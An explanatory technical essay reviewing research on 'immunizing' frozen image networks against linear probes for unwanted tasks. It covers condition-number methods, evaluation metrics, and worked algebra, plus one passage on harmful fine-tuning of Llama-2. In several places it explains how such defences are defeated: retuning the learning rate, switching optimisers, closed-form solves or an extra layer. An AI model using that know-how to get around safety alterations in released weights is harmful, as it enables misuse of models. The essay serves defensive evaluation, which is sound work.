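# Suppressing Unwanted Tasks in Frozen Image Networks, Measured by Linear Probes

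## Frozen image networks, linear probes and the aim of suppression

An image network is a neural network that takes in a photograph and returns a label. Developers usually train one on a large, general collection of labelled photographs, most often ImageNet, whose standard version has 1,000 categories, from dog breeds to kitchen tools. Many developers publish the trained weights, so anyone can reuse the network for a new task. One way that takes little compute is to keep the network frozen, meaning its weights don't change, and train a single new layer, called a linear probe, on its outputs. Some researchers now alter networks before release so that a probe does badly on one chosen "unwanted" task while the network still does well on its original task, ImageNet. Suppression is the drop in the probe's accuracy on the unwanted task, compared with the same probe on the unaltered network.

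### From a picture to 512 numbers

ResNet-18, a widely used 18-layer network, takes a colour photograph scaled to 224 by 224 pixels, or about 150,000 numbers. Its early layers apply small filters that respond to edges and patches of colour, and later layers combine those responses into larger patterns. The last of these layers produces 512 maps of where such patterns occur. The network averages each map to one number, and the resulting 512 numbers are the photograph's features. A final layer turns them into 1,000 scores, one per ImageNet category, each a weighted sum of the features. A vision transformer computes its features by cutting the picture into patches and mixing information between them. The one used in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (Zheng, Bai and colleagues, 2025) outputs 768 features.

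The backbone is the part of the network up to the features. Freezing it means keeping its weights, about 11 million in ResNet-18, fixed while training something else on top.

Stanford Cars, for example, contains 16,185 photographs of 196 car models. ImageNet has categories for convertibles and minivans but hardly any for a particular make and model (the Ford Model T is an exception), so the network's own final layer is no use for telling the 196 models apart. A user who wants a car-model classifier discards that layer, runs each photograph through the frozen backbone once, and stores the features in a table with 16,185 rows and 512 columns. The new layer can be trained on this table alone. It needs 512 weights for each of the 196 models, or about 100,000, which is roughly a hundredth of the number in the backbone. Random guessing would give an accuracy of about half a percent. A probe usually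 does far better, because the features that distinguish ImageNet's categories also contain much information about grilles, rooflines and headlamps, even though nobody trained the network to distinguish these models.

Instead of probing, users can retrain every weight of the network (full fine-tuning), or leave the weights alone and modify the input pictures (prompting). According to *Probe-Me-Not* (Ding, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), full fine-tuning often performs well but can be unstable and can overwrite what the network had learned, prompting loses more accuracy, and probing is stable and takes little compute. Probing also suits a user whose collection of photographs is too small to train a network from scratch.

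### Training the probe

Write $f_\theta(x)$ for the features that a backbone with weights $\theta$ outputs for a photograph $x$, and $y$ for the correct label. The probe is a table of weights $W$, here 512 by 196, and training means solving

$$\min_{W} \sum_{(x,y)\in D} \ell\big(W^\top f_\theta(x),\, y\big),$$

where $D$ is the set of labelled car photographs and $\ell$ is a loss, a number that grows as the scores move away from the right answer. Only $W$ stands under the minimum. The backbone weights $\theta$ appear in the formula but the user never changes them, and whoever chose $\theta$ has therefore fixed the terms on which every later probe has to work.

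A linear probe is usually trained by gradient descent, which starts with arbitrary weights and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction in which the loss falls fastest. With the usual losses, the loss surface is a single bowl, with no higher local minima where descent could get stuck. The shape of the bowl still affects how quickly descent reaches the bottom. The Hessian describes how sharply the bowl curves in each direction, and the condition number is the ratio of the sharpest curvature to the shallowest. A few steps reach the bottom of a round bowl, whose condition number is close to one. A large condition number means that the bowl is a long, narrow trough, where steps short enough to be safe across the steep sides make hardly any progress along the nearly flat floor.

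### The defender and the user

Publishers have reason to care about this because a backbone good enough to tell car models apart may also be useful for other tasks, including harmful ones. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of someone adapting an object-recognition system to turn commercial drones into target-seeking munitions. Ding and colleagues add the example of classifiers that guess people's traits for discriminatory purposes.

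Existing safeguards are mostly legal or organisational, and they are weak once others have the weights. Zheng and Yeh (2023) point out in *IMMA* that users can ignore a licence and delete a safety filter. Restricted-access agreements fail when someone leaks the weights, as happened with Meta's language model Llama. Keeping the weights private and selling only the features through an online service does not prevent probing, because a probe needs only the features. These weaknesses make a safeguard inside the weights appealing.

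The defender owns the network and alters it once, before release. At that point the defender has full access to the weights and the ImageNet data, and usually has some examples of the unwanted task. Ding and colleagues consider defenders who have labelled images of that task, unlabelled images, or only a description in words. After release, the defender has no control over the user (mostly called the "attacker" or "malicious user" in the literature), who chooses the photographs, learning rate, optimiser and length of training. The defender does not learn of these choices.

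This kind of suppression assumes that the user will train a linear probe, and how safe that assumption is depends on how the network is released. A customer of an online service that returns only features cannot retrain the backbone. Someone who has downloaded the weights can fine-tune all of them, and a defence built only against probes gives no assurance in that case. Henderson and colleagues also observe that restricting access to one model achieves little if an equally capable one is free to download, and the same is true of altering a model. Zheng and colleagues took the networks for their experiments from a public software library, where the unaltered versions remain available. Suppression therefore makes practical sense mainly for a network that has no available equal when it is released.

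*Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets out three requirements for the defender: primary utility, harmful inadaptability and benign adaptability. In the running example, the altered network must keep its accuracy on ImageNet, a user must get poor accuracy on the 196 car models, and a user with an unrelated task, such as telling flowers apart, must do about as well as with the original network. It is easy to meet only some of these. A backbone that outputs 512 zeros for every picture makes all probes fail, so it meets only the second requirement, and an unaltered backbone meets only the first and third. Meeting all three is hard because the same features serve several tasks. For example, a network that can no longer detect the shape of a roofline may also start confusing ImageNet's convertibles with its minivans.

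Researchers have applied the third requirement less strictly than the other two. Ding and colleagues ask only that the effect on tasks nobody considered in advance be small, and do not guarantee any particular performance on them. In the formal definition that Zheng and colleagues use, the only "other task" is the original one, so a network can satisfy it without being tested on flowers or any other new task. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024), a paper on language models, lists the equivalent condition as optional because a defence would still protect without it. The paper also notes that if harmless users cannot train the model either, they have a reason to undo the defence, and they far outnumber harmful users.

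The experiments on cars, flowers and countries use harmless tasks as stand-ins and do not measure a real harm. Zheng and colleagues used Stanford Cars and Country211, both already common tests of how well a network transfers to new tasks. In Country211, the task is to name the country a picture belongs to, with 211 countries and 150 training pictures for each. Harmless substitutes have a practical justification, since a public collection of pictures for a dangerous task could help the people it is meant to hinder. But results on them may not carry over to harmful tasks. Telling 196 similar cars apart depends on fine detail, and a harmful task with two or three very different classes might survive a treatment that ruins accuracy on the cars. Ding and colleagues ran a test somewhat closer to a real harm, in which the unwanted use was military and the permitted use civilian, though they still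 measured accuracy at sorting pictures.

### Where the idea came from

This line of work began with text, in a paper that Henderson and colleagues put online in November 2022 and presented at a conference on AI and ethics in August 2023. Their goal, which they called task blocking, was to make a model that stays useful for its intended purpose but is so hard to adapt to a harmful one that the user might as well start from scratch. Their method simulates the misuse during training. An inner loop fine-tunes the model on the harmful task for a few steps, as a user would, and an outer loop then changes the model's starting weights so that this fine-tuning works poorly. They tested the method on a very small language model and a set of professional biographies, where they aimed to stop the model from learning to identify gender while keeping its ability to identify profession. Even after a search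 over 50 fine-tuning settings, the blocked model identified gender about as well as one with random starting weights. They left to later work whether such a model could still be fine-tuned for other harmless tasks in general.

Zheng and Yeh introduced the term "immunization" for text-to-image models in November 2023, in a paper that appeared at a computer-vision conference in 2024. Until then, artists who did not want a model to copy their style could only add faint noise to their own pictures to spoil training. Zheng and Yeh proposed that the model's publisher instead alter the weights before release. They were also motivated by a weakness in existing methods for erasing a style from a model. They showed that a few rounds of fine-tuning, which took little compute, restored the style.

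Work on image classifiers followed with *Learning to Obstruct Few-Shot Image Classification over Restricted Classes* (Zheng, Yang and Yeh, 2024), which covers users who have only a few pictures per class. Zheng, Yang and Yeh make the generous assumption that the defender knows which learning method the user will apply. They distinguish their goal, the "prevention of learning" of classes that a user might add later, from machine unlearning, which makes a model forget classes it already knows.

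Methods aimed at linear probes came last. Ding and colleagues posted EncoderLock in November 2024 and published it at a security conference in 2025, the same year Zheng, Bai and their co-authors published the condition-number approach. Linear probing is a narrower target than fine-tuning and easier to reason about. It is hard to prove anything about where training will end when the user can change every weight, but a user who trains a probe changes only $W$, so the features determine the result and one can analyze exactly what the defender has done to them.

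### Slowing a probe and removing what it needs

A probe can fail on the altered network because it trains too slowly, or because even the best possible probe would do badly. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* makes a closely related distinction for language models. A defence has strong resistance if the model never passes a set level of harmfulness, however long the attacker trains it, and weak resistance if the model passes that level only after more training steps than the attacker can run. For the cars, the corresponding weak aim is to slow the probe's training, and the strong aim is to lower the best accuracy any probe could reach.

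Suppose two car models differ in only one of the 512 features, and the defender divides this feature by 100. The information is still there, because a probe with a weight 100 times larger for that feature gives exactly the same scores as before. But gradient descent has to find the larger weight, and the loss surface in that direction is now 10,000 times flatter, since curvature scales with the square of the feature's size. If the other features still determine the step size, progress on this weight slows by about the same factor. If the defender instead sets the feature to zero, no weight can tell the two cars apart, however long the probe is trained.

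The first case holds for any invertible matrix $A$. If the defender multiplies the features by $A$, a user who replaces the weights $W$ by $(A^{-1})^\top W$ gets back the original scores for every photograph. Zheng and colleagues, in the 2025 paper, note that an invertible linear backbone loses nothing on the original task, and they count this in favour of their method because it preserves accuracy on that task. The same algebra applies to the unwanted task, so a linear, invertible change can make the cars very slow to learn but cannot lower the accuracy that a fully trained probe could reach. Real backbones are not linear. Retraining the last layers of a ResNet can both slow a probe and discard detail, so for deep networks only experiments can show how much of each has happened.

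Accuracy after a fixed number of passes through the data does not settle this, because a probe that has stalled can show the same low number as one that has reached its ceiling. Telling them apart requires training for much longer or using a method that does not depend on the shape of the loss surface. With squared error as the loss, a user can compute the best weights for a table of 512 columns directly. Newton's method, which uses the Hessian to rescale each step, also copes with narrow troughs, and *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* proposes it as a test for any defence that relies on the user choosing gradient descent. Slowing a probe therefore protects against a user who is impatient or sticks to the default settings. There may be many such users, but that is an empirical question.

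Henderson and colleagues distinguish increasing the computation a user needs from increasing the data a user needs, and the second is not necessarily the same as either aim. A probe trained to convergence on five photographs per car may do badly on new photographs even though the features contain all the information it needs, and more photographs would fix that.

Removal here refers only to what a single linear layer can extract from the features. Such a layer may be unable to separate two car models that a classifier with one more layer separates easily, and a user is free to train that classifier on the same stored table of features.

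## How suppression and retained accuracy are measured

Researchers measure suppression either by training a probe and counting its mistakes, or by computing a property of the features without training anything. The two methods can disagree. A network may score very well on the second even though a user who spends long enough training a probe can still get an accurate one.

### Accuracy on the two tasks

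The direct measure is test accuracy, the share of new photographs for which the probe gives the correct class its highest score. If this accuracy is $A_0$ on the unmodified network's features and $A_I$ on the altered network's, suppression is

$$A_0 - A_I$$

in percentage points. A probe that labels 3,000 of 10,000 test photographs correctly on the unmodified network and 1,800 on the altered one has lost 12 points, from 30% to 18%. Both figures depend on the learning rate, the optimiser and the length of training, so they describe a network together with a training recipe.

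Retained accuracy is measured by the same comparison on ImageNet's test photographs, using the network's own final layer instead of the probe. The same loss can look small or large depending on how it is reported. A fall from 70% to 64% is a loss of six percentage points, a loss of about 9% of the original accuracy, or a 20% increase in errors, from 30 to 36 per hundred photographs.

An average over 1,000 categories can also hide large losses in a few of them. Every ImageNet category has the same number of test photographs, so a network that got all the photographs in ten categories wrong would lose at most one percentage point of overall accuracy. About ten of the categories are types of car, and these are most at risk when the unwanted task is telling car models apart. Reporting their accuracy separately is more informative than reporting only the total.

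### The test datasets

Five public datasets serve as unwanted tasks in the experiments on linear probes covered here.

| Dataset | What the probe has to name | Classes | Accuracy of random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Cars | car model | 196 | 0.51% |
| Country211 | country | 211 | 0.47% |
| Food-101 | dish | 101 | 0.99% |
| Flowers-102 | kind of flower | 102 | 0.98% |
| VMMRdb-196 | vehicle make and model | 196 | 0.51% |

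Classifying Stanford Cars requires features that preserve small differences in shape between cars. VMMRdb-196 requires similar features, but its photographs come from around the internet. Flowers-102 depends more on colour and petal shape, which a network trained on ImageNet represents well even though ImageNet has hardly any flower categories. Food-101 depends on texture and colour, and it overlaps with ImageNet because pizza, guacamole and ice cream are categories in both. Other things being equal, this overlap should make Food-101 harder to suppress without harming ImageNet accuracy.

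Country211 has no single kind of object to recognise, so a probe has to use buildings, vegetation, road signs and other clues to the location. Zheng and colleagues describe its pictures as satellite images but give its source as YFCC100M, a collection of user-uploaded photographs and videos.

The tasks differ greatly in difficulty. Li and colleagues trained probes on an unmodified ResNet-18 and got an average accuracy of 75% on Flowers-102, 48% on Food-101, 28% on Stanford Cars and 12% on VMMRdb-196.

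### The relative immunization ratio

Zheng and colleagues score their altered networks with the relative immunization ratio (RIR), which requires no trained probe. It uses the Hessian of a linear probe's squared loss, which is $X^\top X$ up to a constant factor, where $X$ is a table of features with one row per photograph. The symbol $\kappa$ denotes this Hessian's condition number.

The original definition is for a linear backbone, a matrix $\theta$ that multiplies the raw input numbers:

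$$\mathrm{RIR} = \frac{\kappa(H_U(\theta))\,/\,\kappa(H_U(I))}{\kappa(H_O(\theta))\,/\,\kappa(H_O(I))}$$

Here $H_U$ and $H_O$ are the Hessians for the unwanted and original tasks, respectively. The identity matrix $I$ leaves the inputs unchanged, so each fraction compares the backbone's features with the raw inputs. Zheng and colleagues want the upper fraction to be large and the lower one small, which makes RIR much greater than 1.

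Suppose each picture consists of only two numbers, uncorrelated with each other. Over the pictures of the unwanted task, the squares of the first number add up to 4 and those of the second to 1. For the original task it is the other way round. Both condition numbers are then 4. If the backbone doubles the first number, its squares grow fourfold, so the sums become 16 and 1 for the unwanted task and 4 and 4 for the original one. The condition numbers are now 16 and 1, and

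$$\mathrm{RIR} = \frac{16/4}{1/4} = 16.$$

Doubling a number is invertible, so a fully trained probe loses no accuracy, and it would lose none at an RIR of 16,000.

The labels do not appear in the formula either. Labelling the Stanford Cars photographs by colour instead of model would not change the RIR, although a probe might learn one of these tasks quickly and the other slowly. How fast a probe learns depends on whether the label information lies in the steep or shallow directions of the loss surface. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) makes the related objection that even with a large condition number, the loss can fall quickly if the gradients near the released weights are large.

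RIR divides the change in the unwanted task's condition number by the change in the original task's, so a high value need not mean that the unwanted task has become much harder. On a table of house prices, Zheng and colleagues' method reached an RIR of 356. The unwanted task's condition number grew 19-fold, and the original task's shrank by about the same factor. A simpler method raised the unwanted task's condition number 90-fold but scored only 1.2, because it raised the original task's nearly as much. RIR could even be 9 for a network that makes the unwanted task slightly easier, if that task's condition number fell to 0.9 of its starting value and the original task's fell to 0.1. Zheng and colleagues print both fractions beside the ratio, and readers should look first at the one for the unwanted task.

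For deep networks the comparison with raw inputs makes less sense, since the defender starts from a trained network and a user would otherwise probe that one. Zheng and colleagues therefore replace the raw inputs with the features of the initial network, whose weights are $\theta_0$:

$$\mathrm{RIR}_{\theta_0} = \frac{\kappa(\tilde H_U(\theta_I))\,/\,\kappa(\tilde H_U(\theta_0))}{\kappa(\tilde H_O(\theta_I))\,/\,\kappa(\tilde H_O(\theta_0))}$$

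The weights $\theta_I$ are those of the altered network, and the tilde marks a Hessian computed from a deep network's features. If the condition number rises from 1,000 to 3,000 for the cars and falls from 500 to 400 for ImageNet, the result is 3 divided by 0.8, or 3.75. The initial network scores 1 by definition. A value of 3.75 here can't be meaningfully compared with 356 in the linear form, because the two have different reference points.

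### Estimating a condition number from 100 photographs

Citing memory limits, Zheng and colleagues computed the deep-network ratio on 20 random groups of 100 training photographs, rather than on all the photographs, and reported the averages. Each photograph has far more than 100 features, but a Hessian computed from 100 photographs has rank at most 100. At least 412 of the 512 singular values of each ResNet-18 Hessian are therefore exactly zero. The condition number is defined using the smallest nonzero singular value, so it excludes these zeros.

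That smallest value depends heavily on which photographs are in the group. If two of them have almost the same features, the value drops close to zero and the condition number becomes very large. If their features are identical, the value is exactly zero, so the definition excludes it and the condition number falls again.

The estimate also depends on the size of the group. If 512 features are independent random numbers with the same spread, the true condition number is 1, but random matrix theory predicts an estimate of 6 or 7 from 100 photographs and one on the order of 10,000 from 500. The second estimate is so large because the smallest singular value is close to zero when there are about as many photographs as features. Averaging over 20 groups reduces the noise but not this bias. Some of the bias should cancel in RIR, which compares estimates from groups of equal size, but it may not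 cancel evenly when the alteration has changed the shape of the features.

A group of 100 photographs also leaves out at least 96 of the 196 car models and at least 900 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Using the whole dataset need not take much memory, because the Hessian is a sum with one term per photograph. A program can add the terms in batches and keep the running total in a 512 by 512 matrix, which takes about two megabytes.

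Averages of ratios also need care. In an experiment on 90 pairs of handwritten-digit tasks, Zheng and colleagues report an average RIR of about 70 for a rival method, with a standard deviation of 54. Dividing the averages of RIR's two fractions, 3.2 and 0.76, gives only about 4. They also used RIR, along with test accuracy, to decide when to stop altering each network, so the networks' RIR scores are not independent evidence of suppression. That evidence has to come from trained probes.

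Li and colleagues summarise the same matrix with the participation ratio, which is the square of the sum of its singular values divided by the sum of their squares. It measures roughly how many directions the features spread over. In the two-number example, it falls from 1.47 to 1.12 for the unwanted task. Very small singular values hardly affect it, so it varies less from sample to sample than the condition number. However, it doesn't take the labels into account either.

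### The similarity gap ratio

The similarity gap ratio, SGR, does depend on a trained probe. Zheng and Yeh devised it for text-to-image models, where it compares how closely generated pictures resemble a reference. Li and colleagues credit its extension to classifiers to Sarker, Ibn Abdul Hakim and colleagues (2026), in *Immunizing Models Against Harmful Long-Horizon Fine-Tuning via Contractive Optimization Dynamics*, the paper that introduced an immunization method called CLAMP. For a single pair of accuracies,

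$$\mathrm{SGR} = 100 \times \frac{A_0 - A_I}{A_0},$$

so a fall from 40% to 30% gives an SGR of 25. A negative value means that the altered network is easier to adapt to the unwanted task than the unmodified one.

In their experiments on classifiers, Li and colleagues compute this ratio after 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 passes through the training data and average the five results. The average mixes slow learning with a lower final accuracy, as these invented figures show:

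| Passes through the data | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified network (%) | 60 | 70 | 75 | 78 | 78 |
| Altered network (%) | 45 | 63 | 72 | 77 | 78 |
| Gap ratio | 25 | 10 | 4 | 1.3 | 0 |

The SGR can be 8 even when a user who trains the probe for 50 passes loses no accuracy. Li and colleagues found a similar result on Flowers-102, where they measured an SGR of 5.6 for the condition-number method. After 50 passes, the probe reached 78.7% accuracy on the modified network and 78.1% on the unmodified one, a difference within the variation between runs, so the positive SGR reflects a delay in the probe's learning.

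Dividing by $A_0$ also inflates small losses on hard tasks. The same method lowered average accuracy from 75.2% to 71.2% on Flowers-102 and from 11.7% to 7.8% on VMMRdb-196. Both losses are about four points, but the second gives an SGR of 36. How serious an obstacle that is depends on how useful the original probe was to a user, given that it was already wrong seven times out of eight.

SGR also has a ceiling below 100, because even random guesses are sometimes right. This hardly matters with 196 classes. But on a balanced two-class task with an original accuracy of 90%, complete suppression lowers accuracy to 50%, for an SGR of only 44. A harmful task with a few broad classes could therefore have a low SGR even when suppression is complete.

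### Relative Fine-Tuning Deviation

Ill-conditioning the loss surface does not guarantee that immunization will persist, so *Model Immunization by Trapping Harmful Finetuning* introduces Relative Fine-Tuning Deviation (RFD), which it calls an extrinsic metric, to evaluate how well the protection lasts. RIR, by contrast, describes the features at the moment of release. Evidence of persistence applies only to the kinds of fine-tuning tested, and comparing two methods by RFD requires the same optimiser, learning rate and number of steps for both.

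### What a fair comparison needs

The experimenter has to tune the probe's learning rate separately for each network. Suppose an alteration only divides every feature by 10. The condition number stays the same, but the loss surface becomes 100 times flatter in every direction, so a probe trained at the old learning rate barely changes. Raising the learning rate 100-fold undoes the effect completely, but with a fixed learning rate, the alteration would look like suppression. Li and colleagues used the best learning rate for each dataset when they tested the condition-number method. In their linear experiments, Zheng and colleagues chose at every step the step size that lowered the loss most.

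Any change to the probe has to apply to the unmodified network as well. When Li and colleagues replaced plain stochastic gradient descent with Adam, an optimiser that gives each weight its own step size, average accuracy on Stanford Cars rose from 23% to 30% for the altered network and from 28% to 36% for the unmodified one. The gap between them was about 5 points before the change and 6 after it. Comparing the altered network's 30% with the unmodified network's earlier 28% would have wrongly suggested that the suppression had vanished.

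A report should also give the probe's accuracy at convergence, which may take more than 50 passes to reach. On VMMRdb-196, the probe on the unmodified network reached 14.7% after 50 passes with plain gradient descent, but averaged 17.3% over the five checkpoints with Adam. The unmodified network's features can therefore probably support accuracy above 14.7%, and the altered network's features may also support higher accuracy than the probe reached after 50 passes.

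Benign adaptability must be tested separately, by training a probe for an unrelated new task on both the original and the altered network. If accuracy falls by 30% on cars, the unwanted task, and by 28% on flowers, the new task, the alteration has mostly made the features worse in general.

The last requirement is a control network that gets the same extra ImageNet training, in the same layers and for the same time, but without the suppression term. This control is needed because extra training changes a network by itself. In Zheng and colleagues' ResNet-18 experiments with Stanford Cars, one rival method left RIR at 0.97, meaning no immunization by that measure, yet lowered ImageNet accuracy by nearly five points. Their own method lowered it by about six. They compare their method with the initial network and three other immunization methods, but not with a network trained for longer without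 suppression, so their figures cannot show how much of the accuracy loss came from suppression and how much from further training.

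## Why badly conditioned features slow a linear probe

Zheng and colleagues derive their condition-number method from a simplified case in which the backbone is linear. A linear backbone is much simpler than a ResNet, but a few lines of algebra give its exact effect on a probe. This algebra shows how one change to the features can slow the probe's training on the unwanted task while speeding it up on the original task, and why the probe's best accuracy stays the same.

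### The Hessian of the probe

Let $D$ numbers describe each picture, written as a row $x^\top$. The backbone is a square matrix $\theta$, so the features $x^\top\theta$ are also $D$ numbers. Stack all the pictures of a task into a table $X$ and their labels into $Y$. A probe with weights $w$, trained with squared error, minimises

$$\|X\theta w - Y\|^2 .$$

Differentiating twice with respect to $w$ gives the Hessian, up to a factor of 2:

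$$H = \theta^\top K\theta, \qquad K = X^\top X .$$

Zheng and colleagues call $K$ the data covariance, although a true covariance would subtract the averages first. Each diagonal entry of $K$ is the sum of squares of one input number over all the pictures, and the other entries measure how pairs of input numbers vary together. Because $K$ includes the averages, a large average creates another steep direction.

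The number of classes does not affect the condition number, because each class has its own column of weights and all the columns share the same $H$.

The defender chooses $\theta$ but cannot change the data, whose covariance is $K_O$ for the original task and $K_U$ for the unwanted task ($K_P$ and $K_H$ in the paper). Both Hessians, $\theta^\top K_O\theta$ and $\theta^\top K_U\theta$, depend on the same $\theta$, so changing it for one task also affects the other.

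### From a condition number to a number of steps

Let $e_t$ be the difference between the probe's weights after $t$ steps and the best weights $w^*$. With a step size $\eta$ that absorbs the factor of 2, gradient descent changes this error by

$$e_{t+1} = (I-\eta H)\,e_t .$$

In a direction where the curvature is $\sigma$, each step of size $\eta$ multiplies the error by $1-\eta\sigma$. If $\eta$ is larger than $2/\sigma_{\max}$, the error in the steepest direction grows at every step and training fails. The steepest direction therefore limits the step size for all the others. With $\eta = 1/\sigma_{\max}$, the error in the steepest direction vanishes after one step, while the error in the shallowest direction shrinks only by a factor of $1-\sigma_{\min}/\sigma_{\max} = 1-1/\kappa$ per step.

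Zheng and colleagues use a more general bound from Bubeck's *Convex Optimization* (2014), which holds for any loss that curves upwards by at least some fixed amount everywhere:

$$\|w_t-w^*\|^2 \le \left(1-\frac{1}{\kappa}\right)^t \|w_0-w^*\|^2 .$$

For large $\kappa$, the right-hand side takes about $4.6\,\kappa$ steps to fall to 1% of its starting value, so doubling the condition number doubles the number of steps. With squared error, the bound overestimates the number of steps by a factor of two, because the error itself, not just its square, is multiplied by at most $1-1/\kappa$ at each step.

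*Convex Optimization* shows that the step size $2/(\sigma_{\min}+\sigma_{\max})$ improves the rate by only a constant factor. A better algorithm can help much more. According to *Acceleration Methods* (2021), plain gradient descent needs a number of steps proportional to $\kappa$, whereas the theoretical limit for methods that use only gradients depends on $\sqrt{\kappa}$. For features with a condition number of 10,000, a method that reaches this limit needs on the order of a hundred steps instead of tens of thousands.

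### The definition of an immunized model

In their Definition 3.1, Zheng and colleagues call a backbone $\theta_I$ immunized if it meets three conditions:

- (a) The unwanted task is much worse conditioned on the features than on the raw inputs: $\kappa(\theta_I^\top K_U\theta_I) \gg \kappa(K_U)$.
- (b) The original task is no worse conditioned than on the raw inputs: $\kappa(\theta_I^\top K_O\theta_I) \le \kappa(K_O)$.
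- (c) The best loss on the original task with $\theta_I$ is close to the best loss that any backbone of this kind could achieve.

Only clause (a) concerns the unwanted task, and it restricts only how fast a probe learns that task. A backbone can therefore meet the definition even if a probe trained for long enough reaches the same accuracy as before. The definition also sets no threshold for $\gg$, so whether a fivefold or a fiftyfold increase is enough is a matter of judgement.

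### An example with two inputs

The following example is a worked illustration and does not come from the paper. Suppose that two uncorrelated numbers describe each picture, its brightness and its redness, and that both average zero. Over the original task's pictures, the squares of brightness add up to 100 and those of redness to 1. Over the unwanted task's pictures, they add up to 4 and 1. The backbone divides brightness by ten and leaves redness alone:

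$$K_O=\begin{pmatrix}100&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad K_U=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad \theta=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Dividing brightness by ten divides its squares by 100. The two Hessians become

$$\theta^\top K_O\theta=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \theta^\top K_U\theta=\begin{pmatrix}0.04&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

| | Raw inputs | After the backbone |
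|---|---|---|
| Condition number, original task | 100 | 1 |
| Condition number, unwanted task | 4 | 25 |
| Steps for the bound to reach 1%, original task | about 458 | 1 |
| Steps for the bound to reach 1%, unwanted task | about 16 | about 113 |

The relative immunization ratio is $(25/4)/(1/100) = 625$. The method works here because brightness varies far too much in the original task but only somewhat too much in the unwanted one. Shrinking brightness tenfold therefore balances the features in the original task, but makes brightness vary too little in the unwanted task, where it becomes the shallow direction.

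Whether the unwanted task becomes slower to learn depends on its labels. Suppose the user starts from zero weights with step size $1/\sigma_{\max}$, and the labels depend on brightness alone. Brightness is the steepest direction in the raw inputs, so the probe learns the task there in one step. On the features, the squared error in the weights takes 57 steps to fall to 1%. If the labels instead depend on redness alone, the probe needs about eight steps on the raw inputs but only one on the features, so the same backbone, with the same ratio of 625, makes the unwanted task easier to learn.

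The convergence bound cannot rule out such cases because it is only an upper limit on the remaining error. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* therefore adds lower limits on the remaining loss, but these guarantee slow progress only if the gradients also stay small during training. For a linear probe, the paper shows that half the squared gradient norm lies between $\sigma_{\min}$ and $\sigma_{\max}$ times the excess loss. It is close to the lower end when what the probe still has to learn lies in the shallow directions, as with the brightness labels.

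The same paper tests the effect of conditioning alone, though on a language model. After fine-tuning on mathematics problems mixed with 20% harmful examples, an ordinarily aligned Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 23.9% of malicious prompts. Adding a training term that worsened the conditioning lowered this to 20.1%, a term that flattened the gradients lowered it to 10.4%, and both together lowered it to 3.7%. This is only indirect evidence about probes, because the loss in fine-tuning a language model is far more complicated than a probe's bowl-shaped loss.

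Zheng and colleagues observed the predicted slowing with linear backbones and real data. They used a table of house prices with 79 input numbers per house. The original task was to predict lot size, and the unwanted task was to predict sale price. They tracked how quickly the probe's weights approached their best values. Compared with the raw inputs, their method's backbone slowed the approach for sale price and sped it up for lot size. Two of the three rival methods slowed it for both tasks.

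### A ceiling on suppression without cost

The defender would like to keep the original task well conditioned and make the unwanted one as badly conditioned as possible. Zheng and colleagues give no limit on this, but one follows from their definitions when $K_O$ and $\theta$ are invertible. Define

$$M = K_O^{-1/2} K_U K_O^{-1/2} .$$

This matrix describes how the unwanted task's pictures spread out once the inputs have been rescaled to give the original task's pictures equal spread in every direction. Let $m_{\min}$ and $m_{\max}$ be its smallest and largest eigenvalues. For every vector $v$,

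$$m_{\min}\, v^\top K_O v \;\le\; v^\top K_U v \;\le\; m_{\max}\, v^\top K_O v .$$

Setting $v=\theta u$, for any $u$ of length one, turns this into a statement about the two Hessians. The largest curvature of the unwanted task is at most $m_{\max}$ times the largest curvature of the original task, and its smallest curvature is at least $m_{\min}$ times the original task's smallest. Dividing one by the other gives

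$$\kappa(\theta^\top K_U\theta) \;\le\; \kappa(\theta^\top K_O\theta)\cdot\kappa(M) .$$

In the example, $M$ has diagonal entries $4/100$ and $1$, so $\kappa(M)=25$. If a backbone gives the original task a condition number of 1, the unwanted task's condition number can be at most 25. The backbone above reaches 25 because it equals $K_O^{-1/2}$, which reaches the maximum for any pair of datasets. A defender with a linear backbone could therefore compute the best one directly. The training algorithm that Zheng and colleagues propose is of practical interest for deep networks, where no such formula exists.

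Clause (b) is looser, because it only requires the original task to be no worse than on the raw inputs. If the original task's condition number stays at 100, the limit on the unwanted task's condition number rises to 2,500. Dividing brightness by 100 instead of 10 reaches this limit. The bound then takes about 11,500 steps to reach 1% on the unwanted task, instead of 113, but the relative immunization ratio is still 625. No backbone can reach a higher ratio with these data, because the inequality also limits the ratio to $\kappa(M)\,\kappa(K_O)/\kappa(K_U)$.

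With the table of features from Stanford Cars, one training step on all 16,185 photographs takes about three billion multiplications. A graphics card that performs ten trillion operations a second could complete even 11,500 steps in roughly ten seconds. The condition number would have to be in the millions to make this kind of training inconveniently slow.

If the two datasets spread over the input directions in the same proportions, $\kappa(M)$ is 1 and the unwanted task can never be worse conditioned than the original one. This always happens when both tasks use the same pictures with different labels. The method would not help a defender who wants to allow a probe for car models but block one for the colours of the same cars, because every backbone would have a ratio of exactly 1. In the house-price experiment, Zheng and colleagues split the houses by zoning category, so the two tasks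 had different inputs.

At the other extreme, the unwanted pictures may vary in a direction in which the original ones do not. $K_O$ is then not invertible, and the ceiling disappears. The defender could set that direction to zero without hurting the original task, which would remove the information instead of only making it slow to learn. In a collection as varied as ImageNet, the pictures probably vary in almost every direction, but they may vary very little in some.

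### Angles between the datasets

Zheng and colleagues explain the limits of immunization in terms of angles, using a formula for the singular values of $H$. The formula relies on the singular value decomposition $\theta = U\Sigma V^\top$, which splits the action of a matrix into a rotation, a stretch along perpendicular axes and another rotation, where a rotation may include a reflection. Let $\sigma_{\theta,i}$ be the amounts of stretch and $u_i$ and $v_i$ the columns of $U$ and $V$. Let $\gamma_j$ and $q_j$ be the singular values and vectors of $K$. Proposition 3.2 in the paper gives the singular values of the Hessian as

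$$\sigma_i = \sum_j \left(\sigma_{\theta,i}\,(u_i^\top q_j)\sqrt{\gamma_j}\right)^2 .$$

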